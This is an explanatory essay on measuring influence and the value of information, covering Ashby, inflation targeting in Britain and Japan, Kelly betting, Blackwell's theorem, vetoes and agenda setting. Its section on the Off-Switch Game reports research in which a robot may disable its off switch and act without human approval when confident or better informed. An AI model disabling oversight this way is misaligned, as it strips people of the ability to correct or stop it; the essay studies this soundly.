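One of Ashby's exercises asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. If the stamp consists of 15,000 dots, each in one of ten intensities, specifying it takes nearly 50,000 bits. If the Queen picks it from three designs that others have submitted, her choice takes 1.58 bits. Ashby asks the reader to explain why the figures differ. They differ because bits measure a choice from a given set of possibilities, not a property of the stamp itself. The artists had already settled almost everything else about the design before the Queen chose.

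When a person makes only part of a selection, whoever makes the rest may want something different. Ashby imagined a husband who decides that the new car must cost less than £1,000 and leaves the remaining choice to his wife, who narrows it down to two models and tosses a coin. The husband gets a car at a price he accepts, but its other features reflect her preferences, and the choice between the two models reflects nobody's. The coin toss still counts as one bit in Ashby's measure. A count of the selection that went into an outcome will therefore include much that came from chance or from people with other aims.

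### A password and a million bits

In 2023 John Wentworth, who studies the theory of goal-directed agents, posed a modern version of Ashby's problem on LessWrong. He asked whether one bit of observation can ever yield more than one bit of optimisation. Here, an agent receives a goal at random, observes part of the world and then acts. Its optimisation is the maximum number of bits that an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome, over all the ways the agent could act. An agent that can choose any one of eight outcomes has 3 bits of optimisation.

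The example of the signaller at the railway points fits the guess that each bit of input raises the score by at most one. Without an indicator, signallers who want the main line get the same results as those who want the siding, so the score is zero. With a reliable indicator, each signaller gets the route they want, and the score is one.

Wentworth and his readers found a counterexample. A channel transmits a million-bit message if the sender also enters the right 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs a million zeros. A sender who has to guess the password will be right about once in a quadrillion attempts, so on average about a billionth of a bit gets through per attempt. A sender who knows the password gets all million bits through, so each of the 50 bits of observation yields 20,000 bits of optimisation.

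Even a single bit of information can greatly increase how much a sender can transmit. Suppose a channel passes a million-digit binary number only if its last digit matches a hidden coin toss. A sender who hasn't seen the toss loses half the messages and gets at most about 500,000 bits through on average, while one who has seen it gets 999,999 through, because the toss fixes only the last digit.

This is consistent with the bound that Touchette and Lloyd proved, which lets each bit of information remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty. Their bound concerns how uncertain the outcome is once the controller has settled on an aim, and the password has hardly any of this uncertainty to remove. A sender without the password can be almost certain that zeros will come out whatever they send, and a sender who has the password and has chosen a message also knows what will come out. The password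 instead increases the number of outcomes the sender can select, from practically one to 2 to the power of a million.

That range is a much better measure of influence. Someone without the combination to a safe can confidently predict that the door will stay shut. Similarly, a citizen may know exactly how a decision will turn out even though officials have excluded them from it.

In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (2023), the pseudonymous dr s, writing on the same forum, tried to disprove the counterexample but ended up accepting it with conditions. dr s models the world as a long string of bits that changes according to fixed rules, which never destroy information. To use a lock in this world, an agent needs to know the password and how the lock works: which bits the rules compare, and which bits they exchange if the comparison succeeds.

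Writing out that knowledge in full takes many bits. In a world of about a billion bits, it takes 30 bits to name one position. Each exchanged bit requires four such names, or 120 bits, so a million-bit message requires 120 million. Measured this way, the agent always knows more bits than it controls. But a regular rule has a short description. "If these two bits match, exchange these two blocks of a million" takes only about 140 bits. dr s notes that real laws of nature likewise hold everywhere, so a short statement covers a vast number of cases.

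dr s concluded that one bit can unlock any amount of optimisation, but only where the world is already set up to respond to it. Depending on the basic operations available, the lock may also use up some specially prepared bits, which dr s calls fuel and which have the same role as the coal in Ashby's crane. Partial knowledge of the rules is a further difficulty. If the agent doesn't know some of them, they gradually scramble the bits it relies on, and the number it can still count on shrinks exponentially.

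One reader of the post objected that the credit belongs to whoever built the switch, because limiting the world to two possible futures takes an enormous amount of optimisation, while the person who flips the switch contributes one bit. The same objection applies to Soares's "go" button, and Ashby would have agreed that the abilities came from building the system. But to find out whose wishes events follow, one should look first at the person who controls the switch, provided that the two futures differ in something that person cares about.

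Another commenter remarked that if nature generally worked like a lock, people would have magic, with tiny gestures producing huge results. Wentworth replied that it quite often does, citing the Haber process, in which knowing the right catalyst lets chemists make fertiliser and explosives in bulk. Institutions probably work this way more often than nature does, because people design them to. For example, a bank pays out on a signature, and an army can move on a sentence from the right officer.

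### Inflation targets

A setpoint is the target that a regulating system works to hold, and choosing one takes few bits even when the number of possible targets is vast. Ashby illustrated this with a search for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. Checking a million atoms a second would take so many centuries that the number would not fit across a page. Someone who asked each second which half of the remaining atoms contained the right one would find it in just over four minutes.

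Suppose a finance minister chooses an inflation target from 16 equally likely options, running from 0% to 7.5% in half-point steps. The choice takes 4 bits. A central bank then makes thousands of decisions to carry it out.

In the United Kingdom the Treasury makes this choice. The Bank of England Act 1998 requires it to define price stability and state the government's economic policy at least once in each year beginning on 1 June, according to HM Treasury's *Monetary policy remit* (2025). The chancellor does so in a letter to the Bank's governor. Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, kept the target at 2% in his letter of 28 October 2026, measured by the 12-month rise in the consumer prices index (CPI).

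According to the Economics Observatory, a website where economists explain policy, ministers chose more than the target's number. They also decided to make the target a single point, to treat overshoots and undershoots alike, and to have the governor explain a miss in an open letter to the chancellor. If each of these three decisions was an even choice between two alternatives, they add 3 bits to the original 4.

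The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee then sets interest rates. It has nine members, four of whom the chancellor appoints directly from outside the Bank, and a Treasury representative attends its meetings without a vote. The committee met every month for nearly twenty years and now meets eight times a year. Since 1997 it has held about 300 meetings, with at least about 2,500 individual votes. It raised the Bank's main interest rate again in November 2026 (Bank of England, *Bank rate increased to 4%*, 2026). The chancellor's 7 bits influence every one of these votes, but information about prices, wages and spending reaches the committee by other routes, as the temperature of Ashby's rooms reached the air conditioners.

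Healey's letter carried almost no realised information. If well-informed observers thought it 99% likely that he would keep the target at 2%, his confirmation gave them about 0.014 bits, a seventieth of the one bit carried by a tap choosing between two equally likely videos.

Politicians in most countries do this less often. The Bank told MPs that many other central banks set their own targets or set them jointly with the government, with reviews perhaps every five years (Financial News, *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical*, 2026). Where a central bank chooses the number alone, elected politicians don't supply even the 4 bits, and can influence the target only through the law and appointments.

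CPI inflation has averaged 2.5% since the Bank of England gained control of interest rates in 1997, against 7.3% over the previous thirty years, according to the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026), an announcement by MPs who oversee the Bank. This is imperfect evidence for the power of a setpoint, because inflation fell in most rich countries over the same decades and Britain had already adopted an inflation target in 1992. The Bank's record against an earlier forecast is better evidence. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean, who later joined the Bank, estimated that inflation would be more than one point from its target perhaps 40% to 60% of the time. The first miss that required the Bank's governor to write a letter to the Chancellor came ten years after independence.

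Since 2021 the record has been worse, and critics disagree with the Bank about why. In the newspaper column *It's not the Bank of England's job to support the Chancellor*, Paul Ormerod notes that inflation rose from 1.5% in April 2021 to 5.4% by the end of that year, and has since been below 2% in only one month, September 2024. He argues that the committee behaves as if its job were to support the chancellor and protect the economy. The Bank says that raising interest rates to offset an energy shock at once would cause swings in output and do little about the cause of the higher prices. The chancellor's letter lets the committee accept a temporary deviation from the target rather than risk such swings.

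Their dispute is largely about what the 2% target leaves open, such as how quickly inflation should return to 2% and how many jobs the country should give up to get it there sooner. The committee makes those decisions, just as the wife chose the rest of the car, and they may matter more to some households than whether the target is 2% or 3%. A chancellor could specify them with a few more bits.

### Japan's missed target

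The Bank of Japan adopted a 2% inflation target in January 2013 and announced it jointly with the government. That April it promised to reach the target in about two years, mainly by buying very large amounts of government bonds. Consumer price inflation was below 2% in every calendar year from 2013 to 2021 except 2014, when a rise in the consumption tax pushed prices up. It passed 2% in 2022, as import costs rose worldwide.

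Choosing a 2% inflation target took as few bits in Tokyo as in London, and the Bank of Japan could see from each month's figures how far it was from the target, but it had little power to raise inflation. A central bank normally does that by cutting short-term interest rates, and Japan's were already close to zero. The bank cut one of its rates to −0.1% in 2016, and by 2018 its assets exceeded the country's annual output, yet inflation barely moved.

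In a review published in 2016, the bank blamed falling oil prices, weak spending after the tax rise and trouble in emerging economies. These explanations are compatible with a lack of power, since a controller with limited strength may hold its target against small disturbances but not larger ones. The British arrangements allow for this problem. Healey's letter says that the committee may judge it necessary to use unconventional instruments if interest rates approach their lower limit. This permission doesn't guarantee that the instruments will be strong enough.

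### When a small input governs

A setpoint needs a regulator that is correctly built as well as strong, as Ashby's owner needed a correctly built thermostat. Conant and Ashby addressed their theorem about regulators and models partly to sponsors who might think modeling a waste of time. A central bank's model is largely its method of forecasting. A review by Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, made 12 recommendations for improving the Bank of England's forecasts, although it found them about as accurate as those of other central banks and private forecasters. That comparison would not reveal any weakness they all share.

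The regulator must also pursue the target it was given. An inflation target is unusually easy to check, because the Office for National Statistics, which is separate from the Bank, publishes the figure every month. When inflation is more than one percentage point from the target, the governor has to write to the chancellor, and write again if it is still that far off three months later. The Bank of England (2026) sent such a letter after inflation reached 3.3% in March, and the governor wrote another in September. The Bank must therefore explain a miss publicly, but it doesn't have to act differently. An agency told to serve the public interest has no such number, so its officials can depart from what people want for a long time before anyone can prove it.

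Fidelity gets harder to check as the regulator becomes more capable than the people who set its target. Ashby hoped that people would use amplification to build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" that could deal with the ills of society. He cited the brain as evidence that this was possible. Genes can't specify adult behaviour in detail, but they can specify a young brain that learns from its surroundings, which gives the adult far more regulatory capacity than the genes could have specified directly. The brain is also a warning about fidelity. Natural selection favoured brains because they helped people to leave descendants, but many people now use theirs to have fewer.

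People also need to be able to change the target later, because they may have chosen badly or come to want something else. If a thermostat's dial breaks off after the first setting, the boiler keeps amplifying that one choice for as long as it lasts, whether or not the choice was good. Britain has changed its inflation target once since the Bank of England became independent. In December 2003 the government replaced a target of 2.5% on an older price index with the present 2% on the CPI. In September 2026 the Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into whether the Monetary Policy Committee's instructions still suit the economy, and the Bank accepts in its evidence that ministers and Parliament should decide.

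According to Healey's letter, the inflation target is forward-looking to keep people's expectations of inflation steady, and firms and unions can build 2% into prices and wages only if they expect it to last. If every chancellor picked a new number, the committee would have to raise or lower interest rates further to get the same result. The yearly letter lets the chancellor choose among 16 options, which gives the channel a capacity of 4 bits a year, but using all of it would make the target harder to hit. As with other rarely used powers, the number of bits sent in a typical year is a poor guide to the channel's importance.

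## What a piece of information is worth

Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, measures an input by how much it improves a decision. Ronald Howard, an American pioneer of decision analysis, set out the method in 1966 in a paper called *Information Value Theory*. The value of information is the payoff a decider can expect when acting on a signal, minus the payoff the same decider can expect without it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, write it in terms of losses:

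v(S) = L₀ − L(S)

where L₀ is the smallest average loss the decider can achieve without the signal S, and L(S) is the smallest with it. The value is never negative, because a decider can always ignore the signal.

### A leak in one of eight flats

Suppose water is leaking in one of eight flats, all equally likely. Flats 1 to 4 are on the east staircase and flats 5 to 8 are on the west. A plumber has time to shut off the water to only one staircase, and will prevent £800 of damage if it is the right one. Without more information, the plumber has an even chance of choosing correctly and so prevents £400 of damage on average.

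A neighbour reports that the leak is in the third flat on its staircase, but doesn't know which staircase. This cuts eight possibilities to two, flats 3 and 7, so the report carries 2 bits. It is worth nothing, because each staircase still has one candidate and the plumber's chance is still even. Another neighbour reports only that the leak is on the west staircase. This report cuts eight possibilities to four, so it carries 1 bit, but it is worth £400 because the plumber now saves the full £800.

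The order reverses if the valves are inside the flats and the plumber has time to enter only one.

| What the plumber knows | Bits | Expected saving, choosing a staircase | Expected saving, choosing a flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | £400 | £100 |
| Position on the staircase | 2 | £400 | £400 |
| Which staircase | 1 | £800 | £200 |
| Both | 3 | £800 | £800 |

For a plumber choosing a flat, a report on its position is worth £300 and a report on its staircase £100, but the two together are worth £700, even though their bits add up. Amin and colleagues prove that the value a signal adds to existing knowledge can be any multiple, large or small, of its value alone. In their example of a very rare disease, neither a doctor's observations nor an AI system's prediction is strong enough to justify treatment, but the two combined may be. A researcher therefore can't find the total value of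 citizens' input by valuing each person's input separately and adding up the results.

Information has value only if it could change what the decider does. In an example from the University of Illinois course *Techniques for Engineering Decisions*, an investor who knows nothing about the market's direction does best to buy high-risk shares. An expert's prediction of a rise adds nothing, because the investor would have bought the shares anyway, but a prediction of a fall leads the investor to choose a savings account instead. Before the prediction is known, the expert's value is the average gain over all the predictions the expert might make.

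The value of information also depends on how confident the decider already is. Suppose a minister wants to build a bypass only if most residents favour it, and thinks it 80% likely that they oppose it. She then sees a poll that has a 60% chance of being right. If the poll finds support, her confidence that residents are opposed falls to 73%, and she still doesn't build. The poll carries about 0.02 bits but is worth nothing to her. A minister who started at 50% would follow the poll and be right 60% of the time.

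*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) shows in general that a very small amount of information is worth nothing to a confident decision-maker, but its marginal value can be infinite for an undecided one. For example, a poll that is right 60% of the time gives the undecided minister 0.029 bits about a question on which she has no view, and improves her chances of being right by ten percentage points. A poll that is right 51% of the time improves her chances by only one point but carries a hundredth of the bits, so the improvement per bit is ten times as large.

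These values assume that the decider uses the signal well. Suppose the confident minister reads the same poll in ten newspapers and takes it for ten independent polls. If it shows support, her confidence that residents are opposed drops below 7%, and she builds. She now always follows the poll and is right 60% of the time, compared with 80% without it. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. They cite evidence that AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances, because the radiologists combined the predictions badly with what they already knew.

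### Signals that everyone would rank the same way

Some signals are better than others whatever the decision. The American statistician David Blackwell worked out which ones in two papers in 1951 and 1953. He compared signals by asking whether one is a garbled copy of the other, meaning that someone could produce it by adding noise to the other. An answer that passes over two of the bad telephone lines described earlier, one after the other, is right 82% of the time, compared with 90% over one line. Anyone with the 90% version could make the 82% version by reversing the answer at random one time in ten. Someone with the better version can therefore copy any strategy open to someone with the worse one, and so can't do worse on average. It follows that garbling can't raise the expected payoff in any decision problem, as *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states.

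Blackwell also proved the converse, which is harder. If every decider, with any prior beliefs and any payoffs, does at least as well with signal A as with signal B, then B is a garbled copy of A. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a proof that starts from all the ways a decider could act on each signal, each described by the chance of taking each action in each state of the world. If B is not a garbled copy of A, it allows some combination of these chances that A does not. One can then choose payoffs that reward that combination, so a decider with those payoffs does strictly better with B.

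The plumber's two reports are a pair of this kind. Adding noise cannot turn the position on the staircase into the name of the staircase, or the reverse, and the plumber's preference depends on where the valves are. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the ranking as a partial order, in which some pairs of signals are unranked. A single number, by contrast, ranks every pair. A count of bits agrees with Blackwell's ranking where his theorem applies because, by the data processing inequality, a garbled copy cannot carry more bits than the original. For any other pair, even if one signal carries more bits, at least one possible decider would be better off with the other.

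Neither an election result nor a sack of letters to ministers can be made from the other by adding noise, so which is more informative depends on the decision they are used to make.

### Kelly's gambler

Bits and value coincide in one famous case, which J. L. Kelly described in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). A gambler has a private wire that carries the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams before the bookmakers hear them, so the gambler can still bet at even money. If the wire never errs, the gambler stakes everything on each game and wins every time. Each result is one bit, so the gambler's capital doubles once for every bit received.

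Now suppose the wire is right only 90% of the time. Staking everything still gives the highest average winnings, but the average is misleading. After ten bets the gambler has a 35% chance of holding 1,024 times the original sum and a 65% chance of holding nothing, and a gambler who carries on will certainly go broke. Kelly instead considered staking a fixed fraction of the capital on each bet. The best fraction is the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong, here 80%. Each win then multiplies the capital by 1.8 and each loss by 0.2, so the long-run growth in doublings per bet is

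0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.531

The wire has the same error rate as the bad telephone line, so it also carries 0.531 bits per game. At fair odds a gambler without a wire can't make the capital grow, so the whole growth rate, about 44% per bet, comes from the tips. Kelly showed that the best growth rate also equals the information rate when there are many possible outcomes. If the odds are unfair but the bookmaker takes no cut, the tips still raise the best growth rate by the number of bits they carry. If the bookmaker takes a cut, the two are no longer exactly equal.

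Kelly had considered giving every error a cost and comparing wires by their average cost, which is close to what Howard later did. He rejected this as too general to shed light on communication, since the costs would depend on things outside the system. Yet his own result, as he spelled out, requires that the gambler can reinvest the winnings and vary the stake, and that the game goes on indefinitely. If it stopped after a fixed number of bets, the best stake would depend on how the gambler valued a fortune compared with being broke.

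Kelly considered a gambler who cannot reinvest his winnings because his wife allows him to bet only one dollar a week. The gambler should bet the whole dollar every week. A tip that is right 60% of the time earns him an average of 20 cents, and one that is right 90% of the time earns him 80 cents. The better tip carries eighteen times as many bits but earns only four times as much.

The logarithm enters because each bet multiplies the capital, and the logarithms of the multipliers add up over many bets. In a single decision, bits and value match only if the payoff is logarithmic. Amin and colleagues show this for a forecaster whose loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome. Someone who gave the event a probability of a half loses 1, someone who gave it a quarter loses 2, and someone who ruled it out has an infinite loss. The value of a signal to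 this forecaster is its mutual information with the event. If the loss is instead the squared error, the value is the reduction in variance.

Living populations can meet Kelly's conditions because they grow by multiplication. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, describe species that hedge against a changeable environment by producing individuals of different types, much as the gambler keeps some money back. If the types can respond to a cue, the mutual information between the cue and the environment governs how much the cue can raise the population's growth rate.

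A referendum on leaving a union of states meets none of the conditions. The country decides once, or once in a generation, so gains and losses can't average out over many rounds. It can't put 80% of itself outside the union and keep 20% inside as a hedge, and there is no reason to think that the harm of a wrong choice follows a logarithm. A public investment fund that spreads its money over many projects each year and reinvests the returns comes much closer to meeting the conditions. Even then, Kelly's result covers only how fast the money grows, and citizens may want other things from the fund.

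### The most that a bit can buy

The Soviet physicist Ruslan Stratonovich found a more general link between bits and value in the 1960s. His 1975 book on the subject appeared in English as *Theory of Information and its Value* (2020). He asked how much a decider could gain from a given number of bits if they were the best possible bits for the purpose. In the notation that Belavkin, Pardalos and Principe (2024) use in *Value of Information in the Mean-Square Case*, the answer is

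V(I) = U(I) − U(0)

where U(I) is the highest expected payoff that any signal carrying at most I bits about the state of the world would allow, and U(0) is the best the decider can do with no signal. Read in the other direction, the same curve gives the fewest bits that could support a given level of performance.

*Data, Information and its Value* (Belavkin, 2024) gives an explicit formula for a choice between two options, one right and one wrong. If both are equally likely to be right, the minimum information needed to reach a given success rate is one bit minus the entropy of that rate.

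| Share of decisions that are right | Fewest bits per decision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 |

The first bits of information help the most. Raising the success rate from 50% to 60% takes 0.03 bits, while raising it from 90% to 100% takes 0.47. Early bits also improve estimates of a quantity the most. Belavkin and colleagues show that if the quantity follows a bell curve, each further bit can at best halve the typical error. A council that can predict next year's demand for school places to within about 400 could narrow that to 200 with one bit and 100 with two.

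Belavkin uses the curve to judge forecasts of whether the price of Bitcoin will rise or fall the next day. Being right 53% of the time requires only 0.0026 bits of information a day. If past prices carried 0.2 bits about the next day's direction, the best possible forecaster would be right 76% of the time, and the 53% forecaster would be wasting nearly all the information.

The curve shows the most that a given number of bits can be worth, but a signal can be worth far less. The plumber choosing a staircase could gain the full £400 from one well-chosen bit, while the neighbour who knew the position on the staircase supplied two bits worth nothing. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (Belavkin, 2014) also describes a lower limit, the worst result that the same number of bits allows. In the two-option case, 0.53 bits are compatible with being right 90% of the time and with being wrong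 90% of the time, because someone who reads a good tip backwards, or who wants the opposite result as the railway saboteur did, is just as well informed. If only the number of bits is known, the success rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

For a single decision, the ceiling may be out of reach. Suppose the plumber must choose among the eight flats and a neighbour can send one message with two possible values, such as "east" or "west". The plumber can then be right at most two times in eight, or 25%, whereas Stratonovich's curve for one bit gives 63%. To get close to 63%, the neighbour would have to encode reports about many leaks together, for example by using a thousand bits for a thousand leaks. Stratonovich defined a separate curve that limits the number of different messages, which gives the 25%, and proved that the two curves converge in the long run. Shannon's measure thus overstates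 what information is worth in one-off collective choices for much the same reason that Kelly's does, because both rely on averaging over many rounds.

Behringer and Belavkin (2025), in *The Value of Information in Economic Contexts*, treat Stratonovich's curve as the most that anyone should pay for information, and argue that the cost of getting it should be kept separate. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz had included that cost, which can make a small amount of information not worth acquiring. Behringer and Belavkin also found that the curve's shape depends on the decider's attitude to risk. For one common type of payoff, greater initial uncertainty raises the value of information only when the decider has little information. The curve therefore converts bits into value only after someone has specified the payoffs.

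### Scrambling the link

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object to payoffs imposed from outside the system. They argue that if a scientist decides what a system's goal is, the resulting measure shows what information means to the scientist, not to the system. They instead define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to keep existing.

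To find the value of the information a system has about its environment, a researcher first decides where the system ends and the environment begins, and over what period to follow them. The researcher then compares the system's actual future with the future it would have if the correlations between system and environment were scrambled. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how well the system maintains itself by its entropy, which stays low while the system remains in the narrow range of states that keep it intact. The information is worth however much better the system maintains itself with the correlations than without them.

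Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the value of information with rocks, hurricanes and birds. Rocks swapped between fields last just as long, so a rock's information about its field has almost no value over a year. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm sea under cool air would be in much the same state an hour later as if it had not been moved. Birds that remember where they hid food would be more likely to die within the year if they were moved to random places, so their memories have a high value. The value can be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. Howard's measure can't be negative because it assumes the best use of the signal, whereas Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the system's actual behaviour.

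Scrambling can also be partial. Suppose a bird uses 6 bits to remember which of 16 trees its food is under and on which of four sides of the trunk, but always digs all the way round. Scrambling the 2 bits for the side would do it no harm, so only the 4 bits for the tree are meaningful. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the meaningful fraction, here two-thirds, semantic efficiency. Bartlett and colleagues report that simulated foragers also had information they could lose without harm. Noise in their food sensors shortened their expected lives only after it passed a threshold, and further noise shortened them more.

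The scrambling test works better for human input than the survival yardstick does. An investigator could ask what a ministry would do differently if it received letters from another country's citizens instead of its own. If it would do nothing differently, the letters have no influence, however many bits they hold. Survival is a worse measure because a state can last for decades while ignoring what its citizens want, and secret police files may help it to last. A change in what schools teach can also matter greatly to parents without affecting how long anyone lives. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's objection to goals assigned from outside does not apply here, because people have goals of their own and can state them.

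### Whose payoff

Howard's definition counts only the decider's payoff, but a signal about people can be valuable to the decider at their expense. Suppose a shop knows that half its customers would pay up to £30 for a coat and half up to £50, but can't tell them apart. If the coats cost the shop nothing, it does best to charge everyone £30, which leaves customers £10 ahead on average. If the shop learns which kind each customer is, which is exactly one bit, it charges each the most they would pay. The shop then gains an average of £10 per customer, and customers lose the same amount. This bit is value-relevant information, since it reveals what the customer wants and changes what the shop does, yet customers would be better off on average if the shop didn't have it.

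Blackwell's theorem has the same limit. Every decider does at least as well with the original signal as with a garbled copy, including a government that wants to find its critics. More accurate information about citizens is good for them only to the extent that the people acting on it want what the citizens want.

Even a well-meaning decider has to combine many people's payoffs. Suppose a town of 100 households must choose between a northern and a southern bus route. The northern route is worth £10 to each of 60 households, and the southern route is worth £50 to each of the other 40. The northern route wins a vote. Compared with tossing a coin, following the vote raises the number of households that get their preferred route from an average of 50 to 60, but lowers the total benefit from an average of £1,300 to £600. The vote therefore improved the decision if one counts households, but not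 if one counts pounds. Neither measure is neutral, because counting households ignores how much each one cares, and adding up pounds gives more weight to those who can afford to pay more. Measuring power by the goals each person could reach avoids choosing one payoff for everyone, but still requires some way to combine the results across people.

A count of bits avoids this dispute because it doesn't require payoffs, so benwr could give a single figure for the whole of humanity. The value of information depends on both the payoffs and the available options, and whoever controls the options can destroy the value of an input without changing the message. If the landlord gives the plumber a key to the east valve only, and closing it does no harm, the plumber will close it whatever the neighbours report. For the same reason, the value of a veto depends on what somebody else has proposed.

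## Vetoes, elections and who writes the options

A veto is the right to refuse a proposal and keep things as they are. Suppose a council draws up building schemes whose worth to residents follows a bell curve around an average of zero, with a spread (standard deviation) of σ. If the council can build whatever it likes, good and bad schemes cancel out and residents gain nothing on average. If residents can refuse, and know what each scheme is worth to them, they turn down the bad half and keep the good half. The schemes they keep are worth 0.8σ on average, and they keep one in two, so the right to refuse is worth

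σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

per proposal. Each answer carries one bit, because yes and no are equally likely. With a spread of £1 million the veto is worth about £400,000 per scheme, and with a spread of £1 billion it is worth about £400 million. The same bit is worth a thousand times more when the stakes are a thousand times larger.

If most schemes are good, residents rarely refuse one and the veto is worth less. The table gives the veto's value compared with approving every scheme.

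| Average worth of a scheme | Share refused | Bits per answer | Value of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.40σ |
| σ | 16% | 0.63 | 0.083σ |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 0.16 | 0.0085σ |

An answer in the last row carries less than a sixth of a bit, but with a spread of £1 billion, the veto is still worth £8.5 million per scheme. That is about twenty times as much as a full bit is worth on schemes with a spread of £1 million.

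The formula assumes that residents judge every scheme correctly and that the council doesn't tailor its schemes to what residents will barely tolerate.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot does better by leaving a person a veto over its actions. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it doesn't know how much a possible action is worth to them. It can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch.

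If the person always chooses correctly, waiting filters out harmful actions just as the residents' veto filters out bad schemes. When the robot's belief about the action's worth is a bell curve centred on zero, waiting gains 0.4σ by the same calculation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that information can't have negative value, since the person's choice reveals whether the action's worth is above or below zero.

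People make mistakes, however. Suppose the robot is certain that an action is worth £100, and the person would press the switch at random half the time. Waiting is then worth only £50, so the robot does better to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch. For a bell-curve belief with average μ and spread σ, they show that waiting gains

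Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × c

where c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and s is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with the action's worth. If the person pressed the switch at random, s would be zero and the veto could only do harm. It is worth more when the robot is less sure of itself or the person is more discerning.

In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that is more doubtful than the evidence warrants waits more readily but does less for the person, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their model assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the action's worth. If the robot had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025)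 adds a step in which the person communicates a preference and the robot uses it to estimate the action's worth. If the person sometimes errs, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is still uncertain.

In both papers, the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, and it lacks only knowledge. But many proposers have their own aims, and knowing what the person will accept helps them avoid a veto.

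### The agenda setter

An agenda setter decides which options go to a vote or a veto. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a setter who makes voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If they reject it, a fallback takes effect, usually one already set by law.

Suppose policies lie along a line, with the status quo at 0, a voter's ideal at 1 and the setter's ideal at 3. The voter judges a policy by its distance from 1, so she will accept anything from 0 to 2. The setter knows this and proposes 2, the acceptable policy closest to 3. The voter accepts, since in this model an indifferent voter votes yes, and ends up one unit from her ideal, as far away as before. Without a veto she would get 3, two units from her ideal, and if she could write the proposal herself she would get 1.

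The outcome depends heavily on the status quo, as the table shows for the same voter and setter.

| Status quo | Setter proposes | Voter's distance from ideal, before | Voter's distance from ideal, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | no change | 0 | 0 |

The voter gains only in the top row, and only because the setter doesn't want to go beyond 3. A veto therefore guarantees her an outcome at least as good as the status quo, but the setter chooses among all the policies that meet that condition. A majority vote gives weaker protection, since just under half the voters may end up worse off than before.

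In this model the vote carries no information, because everyone knows that the voter will say yes. The setter already knows the highest policy the voter will accept, and that knowledge hurts the voter. Suppose the setter instead thinks that this limit is equally likely to be 1.6 or 2. Proposing 2 would leave the policy one unit from the setter's ideal if it passes and three units if it fails, an average of two. Proposing 1.6 is certain to succeed and leaves the policy 1.4 units away, so the setter proposes 1.6. If the voter's limit was really 2, the policy ends up 0.6 units from her ideal instead of 1, because the setter was unsure of her limit.

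Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that offers to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one, although a cost-benefit analysis would choose the same size of new bridge whatever the state of the old one. They also questioned bills before the US Congress in the 1970s whose sponsors hoped to cut waste by making programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. They argued that for programmes a majority could not bear to lose, an agency could use the threat of a zero budget to win a larger one.

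### School budgets

Oregon's schools offered a test of the model. The state limited what each school district could spend without a vote. The limit was based on the district's finances in 1916 and grew by 6% a year. By the 1970s this fallback had little to do with what schools cost. In many districts it was too low to keep schools open, and some had closed them for months after voters refused a budget.

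Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon districts that voted on budgets in 1971. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Districts with a fallback just below that level proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it, or over $100 per pupil on an average proposal of $957. Voters seemed almost entirely unaware of state aid, which averaged $229 per pupil. School officials spent it on top of local taxes instead of using it to reduce them, which raised budgets by about 30%. If voters had known about the aid, nearly all the districts would have been above the $211 threshold, and the threat to close schools would not have been credible.

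Voters rejected 42 of the 111 budgets at the first vote. They passed 25 of these districts' budgets at the second vote, 13 at the third and the remaining four at the fourth. But officials usually changed rejected budgets very little. After the first defeat, 16 of the 42 districts proposed the same amount again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut the figure by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suggest that officials expected more supporters to turn out once closure looked likely. They cite a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget, then passed an identical one when more women with school-age children voted.

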